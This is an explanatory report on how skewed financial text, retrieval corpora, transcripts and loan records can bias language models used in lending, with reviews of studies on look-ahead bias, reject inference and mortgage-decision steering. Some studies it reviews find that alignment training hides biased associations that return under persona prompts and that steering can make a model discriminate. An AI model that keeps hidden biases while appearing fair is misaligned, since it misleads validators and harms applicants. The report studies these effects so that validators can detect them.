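Even if developers kept every web page they collected, a model trained on financial text would learn more about some borrowers than about others. Journalists and analysts write mostly about large listed companies, and they report in later articles how earlier events turned out. Many customers leave no usable record with a bank, and a lender can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A bank can reproduce all these skews when it assembles its own fine-tuning sets and retrieval corpora.

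### Which companies a model knows

Text has a coverage skew if some companies, sectors or countries make up a much larger share of the text than of the cases a bank handles. This matters because a model more reliably learns facts that recur in its training text than facts that appear once or twice.

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by asking models about 197,000 questions on the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, correctly gave 2017 revenue for 54% of companies but 1995 revenue for only 6%, although company filings have been freely available online since 1995.

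The models were much more accurate about larger companies. When the researchers compared companies in the same year, Llama-3-70B had 2.7 times the odds of answering correctly about a company with ten times the market value. For example, if it answered correctly for 30% of companies worth $100 million, that ratio would imply 54% for companies worth $1 billion and 76% for those worth $10 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar effect. The models were also more accurate about companies whose filings more people downloaded.

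Wrong figures also became more common as company size increased, though much less steeply. This was possible because the models declined to give a figure more often for small companies. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably give more correct figures. But even the smallest company in the study was listed on a stock market, whereas a typical small-business borrower appears in hardly any public text.

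A model's recommendations may also be more fixed for large companies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and for selling each of 427 stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They asked for each decision ten times, with the arguments in a different order, and calculated a preference score:

$$\pi = \frac{|N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}|}{10}$$

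A stock scores 0.8 if the model chose to buy it, or to sell it, nine times out of ten. A model that decided by tossing a coin would average about 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The highest-scoring sectors varied by model.

Lee and colleagues interpret these results as a preference for large companies, but the score cannot establish that because it ignores whether the model's answer was to buy or sell. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) gives better evidence of direction, because the models it tested consistently favoured particular products, including Apple and Microsoft stock. Neither study involved loans, and even the smallest companies in the S&P 500 are much larger than most business borrowers.

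### Which banks chatbots recommend

Coverage may also affect which banks chatbots recommend to the public, although published counts differ on who benefits. *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury, a financial technology company, far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. In July, *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* (Crosman, 2026) described a study of consumer-banking questions in which JPMorgan, the largest US bank, had nearly a third of the "mindshare".

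*The Compressed Market*, a July 2026 study of 6,881 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answers by the banking-software company Backbase, also found that big banks dominated, even on small-business questions. Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, appeared in 44% of the small-business answers, and five brands received 70% of all the mentions counted. In eMarketer's *AI Visibility Index*, which covered 5,600 ChatGPT responses from early 2026, Capital One led overall, but fintechs did much better within their own categories.

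The questions and counting methods differed. Backbase counted only brands on lists it drew up in advance, so it would have missed any fintech not on them. On this evidence, chatbots may favour one fintech in some conversations about small-business banking, but they do not generally favour fintechs over banks. The more consistent finding is that a few brands get most of the recommendations.

Backbase also reports that the chatbots never mentioned 67 of the 82 institutions it studied. That count exaggerates the problem, because it includes several Federal Reserve Banks and the mortgage company Freddie Mac, which do not offer current accounts to the public. But it also includes large regional banks such as M&T and KeyBank. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for these omissions, because the chatbots almost always recognised an institution and described it accurately when asked about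 it by name. Three publishers of rankings and reviews, Forbes, NerdWallet and Bankrate, supplied about a fifth of the web pages that ChatGPT and Claude cited, which suggests that much of the skew came from retrieval. A memo-drafting tool that searches the open web could reproduce the same publishers' choices.

### Foreign companies and missing news

The clearest evidence that missing text distorts financial judgements comes from a comparison of an American and a Chinese model. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share prices and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in mainland China. Both models' training data ended around the middle of 2024, and the forecasts were for the end of that year.

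ChatGPT was more optimistic and less accurate than DeepSeek. Its price forecasts were higher by about 13% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts by 68% of average earnings. Its errors were 12% larger on prices and 68% larger on earnings.

A general tendency to be positive about China is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the two models did not differ significantly on US companies or on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. The gap was smaller for Chinese companies that also had a US listing, which attract more coverage in English. It disappeared when the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to both models' prompts.

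These tests are strong evidence that ChatGPT lacked usable information about the companies. Cao and colleagues also argue that the news was probably absent from its training text, rather than present but weakly learned. This is less certain, because two years of news in a prompt might also outweigh weakly learned facts.

A lender cannot correct this skew with a fixed adjustment, because its direction depends on what information is missing. ChatGPT was too optimistic where American media had missed bad news and too pessimistic where the media had missed good news. Adding local documents to the retrieval corpus is a better remedy, if the lender finds them and the system retrieves them.

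Retrieval can worsen the effects of a skewed corpus. Suppose a bank's corpus has 100 passages on the outlook for restaurants, 90 about listed chains and ten about independent restaurants, and the system adds ten passages to each prompt. If all 100 match the question equally well, the choice is effectively random. About one search in three will then return nothing about independents, but the credit officer will still receive a paragraph on the restaurant trade that looks complete.

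Fine-tuning sets develop a coverage skew when staff choose examples for their quality. Someone who wants 500 well-written credit memos will probably find most of them among large corporate loans, where analysts have more time and documents. A model trained on those memos will learn to discuss bond ratings and management structure, but will have few examples of how to assess a plumber who runs a small business with irregular income.

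### Look-ahead bias

A test has look-ahead bias if the model's training text includes outcomes that nobody knew on the date the test simulates. Suppose a validator gives an early-warning tool a company's 2022 accounts and asks whether the company will default by the end of 2024. If the tool's training text includes reports of the company's collapse in 2023, the tool can answer correctly from memory, and the bank will overestimate how well it predicts new defaults. Most research on bias in financial uses of language models concerns this problem, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026).

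On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up". If the same model predicted a rise after reading the original headline, that would be weak evidence that it can interpret news.

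They turned this query into a general test. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability of "up" and "down" is its lookahead propensity (LAP). Average LAP was well above zero for years before the model's training cutoff of December 2023 and almost zero immediately afterwards.

Recalling an outcome is not the same as using it in a forecast, so the researchers also fitted a regression across many companies and dates:

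$$Y = a + b_1 F + b_2\,\mathrm{LAP} + b_3\,(F \times \mathrm{LAP}) + e$$

$Y$ is the actual return, $F$ is the model's forecast from a news headline, and $e$ is the remaining error. If $b_3$ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the model recalls more. The estimate was positive, and a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. In a separate test with forecasts of companies' capital spending, the increase was about 12%.

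The effect vanished in data from after the cutoff, as expected if memory caused it. But LAP was close to zero for nearly every company by then, so the regression had little variation for estimating $b_3$. Also, if major news has headlines that are easier to interpret and outcomes that are easier to recall, $b_3$ could be positive even if the model didn't use memory.

A recall test also needs the right baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a random quarter above 2% gets a higher score than a random quarter below it, so random guessing gives 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards because its general associations with certain dates happened to match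 the outcomes. A validator who used 0.5 as the baseline might have mistaken this for memory. Six of seven modern models nevertheless beat a comparison model that could not have known the answers.

A model's memory does not always improve its forecasts, so a validator has to test for look-ahead bias on the task the bank will use the model for. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. The share of answers close to the true figure was 87% for results published before the model's knowledge ran out and 31% for later results. For an older model used as a control, the share fell by only nine percentage points. But when the researchers supplied earlier accounts and asked for a forecast, they found no significant change in GPT-5.6-Sol's errors relative to the control. When asked to rank US stocks and funds by expected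 return, GPT-5.6-Sol and three other recent models did become significantly worse on average after their knowledge ran out.

### Avoiding look-ahead bias

One remedy is to test the model only on events after its training cutoff, but the official cutoff may be earlier than the actual one. Li and colleagues estimated each model's actual cutoff from 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. They used the month in which accuracy finished falling to a lower level. GPT-5.6-Sol's official cutoff was mid-February 2026, but its accuracy didn't reach that lower level until June. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the official and estimated cutoffs were both February 2025, although the estimate was much less precise.

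Even with the right cutoff date, little data remains for testing. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that the period after a cutoff is too short for statistically reliable conclusions about trading. The problem is worse for lending, because a loan made in July 2026 has had little time to default by December.

The same paper proposes a correction that avoids retraining because the system applies it while the model is answering. The system gives the model a second prompt, designed to bring out memorized information about past outcomes, and subtracts some of the resulting token scores from the scores the model computes with the documents. The correction depends on how well the second prompt brings out that information.

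Point-in-time models avoid the problem because their developers train them only on text up to a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve such models, one for each year-end from 2013 to 2024. Because all twelve are the same size, researchers can compare versions whose training data covered the test period with versions whose data did not. In forecasts of stock returns from headlines, the versions whose training data covered the test period gained 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation.

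These models are much weaker than the ones banks buy. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger point-in-time models, with up to four billion parameters. They concluded that avoiding look-ahead bias means giving up "very little" performance, but their best model averaged 58% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 69% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size and has no such restriction on its training text. A validator could use a point-in-time model as a control in a historical test, but it would be a poor choice for drafting credit memos.

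A bank can also introduce look-ahead bias through its own files. If staff divide loan documents at random between a fine-tuning set and a test set, a 2024 review that records a borrower's default may end up in the fine-tuning set while the same borrower's 2022 memo is in the test set. To prevent this, they can fine-tune only on documents from before the test period and keep each borrower's files in the same set.

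The same date limit should apply to the retrieval corpus in a historical test, but a document's date may not show when its text was last changed. A company may correct its 2022 accounts in 2024, and the bank may save the new version over the old one. Economic statistics are also revised, so Arunkumar and colleagues used the figures as they stood on each forecast date. A bank can do the same only if it has kept the old versions.

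### Complaints and call transcripts

Some skews arise because software records certain people's words less accurately or because those people are less likely to produce text in the first place. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published customers' accounts of their complaints only with their consent, so a model trained on these accounts learns from people who complained to a regulator and agreed to publication.

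Requiring consent to publish can change the mix of complaints in the text data. Suppose that 7,000 people complain about card charges and 3,000 about debt collectors. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second agree to publication, the public file will contain 3,500 accounts about cards and 600 about debt collectors. Debt collection would then make up 30% of the complaints but about 15% of the published accounts. The database also lists complaints without a published account, so a validator can compare the two sets by product, state and company. It does not record race, so the same comparison cannot show whether consent differs by race.

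The bureau also removes personal details before publication, whereas a bank's own complaint letters contain names and dates. The bank's letters don't require consent to publication, so they are a better source for fine-tuning, but they still omit customers who gave up or closed their accounts without complaining. If staff typed up telephone complaints, the file also reflects what they chose to record.

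For telephone calls, the usual first step is speech recognition, which turns the recording into a transcript for the language model to summarise. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words the speaker said, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the software got wrong, left out and added. Every word counts equally, whatever its importance. If the software leaves "not" out of "I have not missed a payment", the error rate is one in six, but the transcript reverses the customer's meaning.

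In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain it. These figures show that large gaps can occur, but they are too old to show how a bank's current system performs. To measure that, the bank needs to compare the system's transcripts of the bank's own calls with careful human transcripts, separately for each accent or group it can identify.

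Even low transcription error rates can make summaries much less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the software gets 5% of words wrong for one group and 10% for another, and the errors are independent. The chance of transcribing a ten-word statement perfectly is then about 60% for the first group and 35% for the second. Some errors are harmless, but others affect amounts, dates or promises to pay.

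Banks can make this skew worse when they clean their data. Speech recognition systems often attach a confidence score to each transcript, and a bank may fine-tune its summariser only on transcripts with high scores. Like a web quality filter, this rule removes some groups' text more often than others', and it leaves the summariser with the fewest examples of the transcripts that are hardest to summarise. If the bank also adds transcripts to its retrieval corpus, a search for "hardship" may miss a customer who said the word but whose transcript shows a different one. Reviewers who compare summaries only with transcripts will also miss these transcription errors, so they need to listen to some of the recordings.

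### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender that trains a model to predict repayment doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Loan officers chose who got loans, partly for reasons the data may not record, so the borrowers are not a random sample of applicants.

Suppose 200 people with short credit histories apply for loans. Loan officers approve 40, mostly people whom a branch manager knows to be reliable, and refuse the other 160.

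| Applicants with short credit histories | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Refused | 160 | 32, if they had received loans | 20% |
| All | 200 | 34 | 17% |

The lender's records contain only the first row. A model trained on them would estimate a default rate of 5% for short credit histories, because the branch manager's knowledge is not in the data. If the lender then approved all such applicants, it would expect 10 defaults in every 200 loans but would see 34.

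The opposite could also be true. Suppose the officers refused most of the 160 out of prejudice, and only four of the 160 would have defaulted. The true default rate for the whole group would be 3%, but the lender's records would be the same. The rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 81%, if all of them would have. The lender cannot narrow this range from its records alone.

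Lenders often fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar recorded details. In this example, that assumption brings back the mistaken 5%. Lenders can also check how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but this covers only those whom another lender approved.

The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. If the lender approved 40 of the 160 refused applicants this way and eight defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 20% for the whole group, give or take about 11 percentage points. The lender would lose money on those eight loans, and the borrowers would face the consequences of defaulting. Few lenders will want to do this on a large scale, and they will normally exclude the riskiest applicants, so those applicants' outcomes remain unknown.

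Credit memos have a similar gap. Files on approved borrowers usually contain a full memo and years of reviews, while a refusal may leave only a short note, so a fine-tuning set of complete memos will consist largely of approvals. The memos also present old judgements as if they were facts about the borrower. One officer may write "inexperienced management" about an applicant with five years in the trade, and another may write it about an applicant with fifteen. A model trained to write memos learns when past officers used the phrase, whether or not it helped to predict default.

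Fine-tuning can change how a model draws conclusions from evidence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used it to correct models' tendency to extrapolate too much from past trends when forecasting stock returns, and the correction also worked on new data. For listed stocks, anyone can check such a correction against later returns. A lender cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so if fine-tuning on old memos makes a model too harsh on short credit histories, the lender may never discover this from its repayment records.

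Old decisions can also influence new ones through retrieval. Some tools could search for past files on similar applicants and add those files to the prompt as precedents. If a new applicant has a short credit history and the tool retrieves ten of the 200 earlier cases at random, about eight will be refusals. The draft memo may then report that the bank usually refuses such applicants, which is true but not evidence that they default.

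Some banks may want to fill these gaps with synthetic examples. Payzun and colleagues recommend altered and synthetic examples for testing how a system handles unusual cases, but warn that uncontrolled ones can distort meaning and give misleading results. Synthetic examples can add unusual wording or rare document types, because a person can check whether the model read them correctly, but they cannot supply the missing repayment outcomes, because whoever invents a refused applicant also has to decide whether that applicant repays.

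## How skewed data reaches a decision

A skewed corpus can harm a loan applicant in two ways. The corpus may contain too few examples of some group or topic, so the model makes more mistakes about it. It may also link a group with a trait, such as unreliability, and the model then uses that link when it assesses someone from the group. Adding more text about a group will usually reduce mistakes caused by thin coverage, but text that repeats the stereotype will strengthen the association.

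### Fewer examples, more mistakes

Gaps in coverage can produce unequal decisions even if the model has learned nothing unfavourable about anyone. Suppose a model that extracts income from applicants' documents misreads 2% of salaried applicants' payslips but 8% of self-employed applicants' accounts, because its training data contained few such accounts. If half of these errors make a qualified applicant look unqualified, the lender will wrongly refuse 10 of every 1,000 qualified salaried applicants and 40 of every 1,000 qualified self-employed ones.

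*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall common facts better than rare ones in every language it examined. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with public training data answer more accurately about people and things whose names appear more often in that data. But these are correlations, and facts about famous subjects may also be easier to guess. Changing the training text and checking whether the model's answers change gives more convincing evidence.

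Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed some of the training data for OLMo 2 and repeated part of its training. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers first found simple facts, such as the capital of France, that the model had learned during one short stretch of training. They then replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact ("Paris" and "France") and repeated the training from the previous saved copy. Accuracy on those facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

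The replaced documents made up at most 4.7% of the text, and the model still did much better than a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. To stop it from learning the facts, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either half of a fact, or 17% to 44% of the text. Evidently the model also learns from documents that do not state a fact directly. Because the experiment covered only short, early stretches of training, it can't show how much a finished model would lose.

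The content of the missing text matters more than its volume. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed selected text from a model's Persian training data. Removing a similar amount at random barely changed accuracy, as long as the evidence for the tested facts stayed in. The model did worse when they removed a subject's name from the Persian text and then put it back in neutral sentences that contained no facts. A bank that wants better coverage of small businesses therefore needs documents with information about them, and boilerplate that only mentions them may not help.

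None of these experiments involved borrowers. They also tested what a model can recall, whereas a lender usually puts the relevant documents in the prompt. Supplying the documents can remove the problem, as it did when Cao, Wang and Yi gave ChatGPT the Chinese news it lacked. It will not help if the model reads certain kinds of document badly.

### From stereotyped text to unequal decisions

The association route depends on four premises:

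1. The corpus links a group with a trait that matters to lenders.
2. The model learns the link.
3. Later training leaves the link in place.
4. The link changes the model's decisions.

*The corpus contains the link.* A program can check for some links by counting words, such as how often "she" appears in documents about nurses, but someone has to judge whether a text portrays a group as unreliable. When annotators recruited by Deas and colleagues rated texts from C4 for harmful stereotypes, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. A validator can therefore trust a corpus's word counts much more than ratings of its stereotypes.

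*The model learns the link.* Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this by training small models from scratch on altered versions of a corpus of about 100 million words. Male terms were twice as common as female ones in the original corpus. In one version, the researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This clearly weakened the models' preference for stereotyped sentences over versions that contradicted the stereotype. Duplicating the same number of random sentences weakened it only slightly, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

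Removing toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the corpus, also reduced the preference for stereotypes more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. These models are far smaller than the ones banks use, and preferring one sentence to another is very different from refusing a loan. But Nadkarni and colleagues got a similar result with two larger models, the one-billion and seven-billion parameter versions of OLMo 2. After they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, both models relied less on stereotypes to work out which of two professionals a pronoun referred to.

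There is also evidence that a model's associations can differ from those in its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes. Of 32 statistically significant associations between ethnic groups and particular kinds of wording, 21 contradicted the frequencies in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. The audit attributes most of the bias to the model rather than to the data. The associations may instead have come from earlier training data, because ClinicalBERT started as a general model trained on books and Wikipedia. In either case, a bank could not predict a model's associations by examining only its own fine-tuning set.

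A model that has learned an association may apply it too widely. *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked nine models to guess a person's gender from a short scene. When the scene contained something associated with women but unconnected to the person, the share of "female" answers rose from 14% to 35%. Averaged over male and female associations, the effect was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved. Details in a loan file that do not describe the applicant might therefore affect what a model infers about the applicant.

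### What later training changes

Developers usually try to reduce biased outputs after pretraining. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. They gave the models neutral openings, such as a statement that a friend is a nurse, and recorded which gender the models assigned the person. They also measured how strongly the models' internal numbers associated each profession with men or women.

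Fine-tuning reduced the bias in the outputs, but the internal associations remained. When the researchers asked the models to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have, the stereotypes came back. The improvement on standard tests did not always carry over to story writing, which suggests that a credit memo could show a bias that did not appear on a multiple-choice test.

Other studies show that later training can strengthen an association as well as hide it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compared versions of a model that handles images and text, and found that an internal imbalance between male and female associations existed after pretraining and grew with instruction training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that later training made the internal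 signal for some biases three to five times as strong. Those biases concern cues in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests, not social groups.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found a different pattern. After later training, the average number of internal states that researchers could interpret as being about race fell from 130 to 52 on explicit prompts, yet implicit bias increased. The paper's explanation is that a model that is less likely to represent race internally is also less able to detect when it is using a stereotype. Later training can hide, strengthen or alter an association, so results from the pretrained version are a poor guide, and a validator has to test the version the bank will use.

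### Strong associations without unequal decisions

The last premise, that associations change decisions, has the weakest support. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested it in eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. To measure association, the study had each model divide 100 points of probability among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school, given only a surname. To measure decisions, it had each model score 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, with everything else the same.

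| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decision score (standard deviations) | Effect shown to be below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 42 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 37 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 0.095 | No |
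| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6 | −0.034 | No |

All eight models also gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare surnames without elite associations, so the difference was not just a response to unusual names. But the associations hardly affected decisions. For five models, the study could rule out an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations or more in either direction. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a statistically significant effect, and its association was one of the weakest.

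The correlation between association and decision effect across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 by the usual formula. A correlation would also be hard to detect because nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini had the strongest association but no measurable difference in its decisions, which shows that a strong association need not lead to unequal treatment.

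The result may not hold for lending. The applicants' files were simple, with four kinds of relevant evidence and, in the main test, explicit weights for scoring that evidence. A stereotype can more easily affect a model's decision when the model must judge whether a borrower's explanation for a missed payment is believable. A version of the test without the weights also found no reliable surname effect, but its files were just as simple. The study also skipped its planned repeat runs and English-language version because it had reached its spending limit.

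In the same study, Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to applicants with *any* surname than to the same applicants without one. The drop was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A validator designing such a test needs to account for this, because comparing only elite surnames with nameless files would make the model appear to penalise the elite.

### Equal mortgage decisions, different internal states

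Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied how a language model makes mortgage decisions, and also looked inside the model. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper presents their own views. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, had to answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

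The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. Its confidence was about the same for both groups. It approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so it was using relevant information.

To compare what happened inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann used its hidden states. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, and after each layer it has a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers. The state at the last token combines information from the whole application, and the model uses it to choose its answer. For each layer $l$, the researchers subtracted the state for the white-associated name from the state for the Black-associated name and averaged the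 result over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it just before answering. But the other numbers in the hidden states grew too, so the difference was about 1% of the size of the whole state both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

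They next tested whether this difference could affect decisions, using a method called activation steering. While the model was processing an application, they added a multiple of the difference to its hidden state:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $d$ is +1 to push the state towards the average for Black-associated names and −1 to push it towards the average for white-associated names. The strength of the push is $\alpha$, which ranges from 5 to 40. For example, if the state has only two numbers, with $h$ = (100, 50) and $\mu$ = (1, −0.5), then $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 40$ give a new state of (140, 30).

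The researchers steered 100 pairs of applications, of which the model had originally approved 32 with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

| Name on application | Original decision | Pushed towards | Effect in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approve | Black-associated average | Almost all became denials |
| Black-associated | Approve | White-associated average | Little |
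| White-associated | Deny | Black-associated average | Little |
| Black-associated | Deny | White-associated average | Little |

The reversals in the first row happened when the researchers steered layers 18 to 24 at the highest strength. Steering late layers had little effect, although the difference was largest there. To test whether the late difference was just noise, the researchers added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, and it reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. This is good evidence that the late difference still contains something that can affect decisions. The low strength does not show that a smaller change is enough, because the difference from layer 46 is longer to begin with.

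### The asymmetry and the placebo tests

Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the uneven results in the table as a directional bias that a test of outputs would miss. The pattern rules out some simple explanations. If any large disturbance made the model deny applicants, pushing approved applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction would also have produced denials. If the difference simply measured the model's estimate of an applicant's risk, subtracting it should have turned some denials into approvals, but it rarely did.

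Part of the asymmetry may come from the applications themselves. The model denied about two thirds of them, and many of those may have been too weak for a push of this kind to get them approved. Comparing applications equally close to the line between approval and denial would help settle this.

The replications also make the asymmetry hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B both made equal decisions across name groups, with internal differences that grew across layers. In Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of Gemma. In Llama, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, which suggests that steering disrupted the model rather than changed how it evaluated applications. A validator therefore cannot assume that an asymmetry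 found in one model will appear in another.

For the placebo tests, the researchers paired two white-associated names or two Black-associated names. The average internal differences were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer decisions. This is evidence that the main result depends on the racial contrast, not just on the names being different. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had scaled the placebo differences to the same length as the original one. In the steering formula, a shorter difference gives a weaker push at the same value of $\alpha$, so some of the gap in results would be expected from length alone.

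Tripathy and Buckmann also used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to search four layers for individual internal features that represent race, and found none. If information about race is spread over many features, a validator who used only this tool could wrongly conclude that it was absent.

### Would such a strong signal arise in use?

No ordinary application has its racial signal multiplied by 40. The average difference is about 1% of the hidden state, so multiplying it by 40 brings it to about 40%. At the signal's normal strength, changing the name changed the decision in only 22 of the original 1,500 pairs.

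Research on the method itself supports this objection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common ways of altering hidden states often push them outside the range that occurs naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases the altered state activates pathways that the model does not normally use, and these may even produce the result the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

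In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) derived an "expertise" signal by comparing hidden states for statements by experts and by novices. They then asked three models whether to hire applicants for an IT job, based on 111 CVs with different names. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, although the internal signals did. Steering away from expertise cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%. Without steering, however, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The signal could therefore change decisions when the researchers steered it strongly, but the model does not seem to have normally relied on it.

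Internal signals sometimes affect a model's outputs at their normal strength. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the professions a model associated more strongly with one gender internally were also the ones it described that way in its outputs. When they removed the gender signal, the results indicated that it had contributed to the gendered descriptions. Removing a signal is a better way to test whether a model uses it than amplifying it. In the mortgage study, though, decisions hardly differed between the groups, so there was little for a racial signal to explain.

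The mortgage study also does not show that later training suppressed a bias the model once had. The pretrained version of Gemma-3 approved every application, whatever the risk, so there were no meaningful earlier decisions to compare. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of instruction training remains unclear. They found that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate, so decisions that are equal in one set-up may not stay equal if the set-up changes.

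Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that regulators consider requiring tests of a model's internal states as well as its outputs. Such tests could help a bank decide which changes to a model need the most careful retesting, but a large difference in internal states is not itself evidence of unequal treatment of applicants. A bank that uses a closed model over the internet normally can't run these tests because it lacks access to the internal states.

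### What a validator can infer

A validator who knows only that a corpus contains little text about a group or topic can reasonably expect the model to make more errors about it, especially when the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The validator can't tell from the corpus alone how many errors there will be or whether they will affect loans.

Stereotyped text supports a weaker inference, because all four premises have to hold. If a validator gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. Stereotyped text is therefore a good reason to test the model's decisions, but it does not show that they are biased. A balanced corpus would not show that the model is unbiased either, since ClinicalBERT had associations that its hospital notes did not support.

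Equal outputs are much stronger evidence, but only about the cases and the change that the validator tested. The true gap in Gemma-3's approval rates probably lies between about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black-associated names and 0.7 points in favour of white-associated ones, by a standard calculation from the 22 pairs with different answers. This estimate covers only short, structured applications with one prompt, so the model could still be unfair when drafting a memo from a borrower's letters or after the bank fine-tuned it. Fuentes and Mueller found that their models' answers to professional questions hardly varied with race or gender, but the reading level differed depending on whether users said they had a high or low income.

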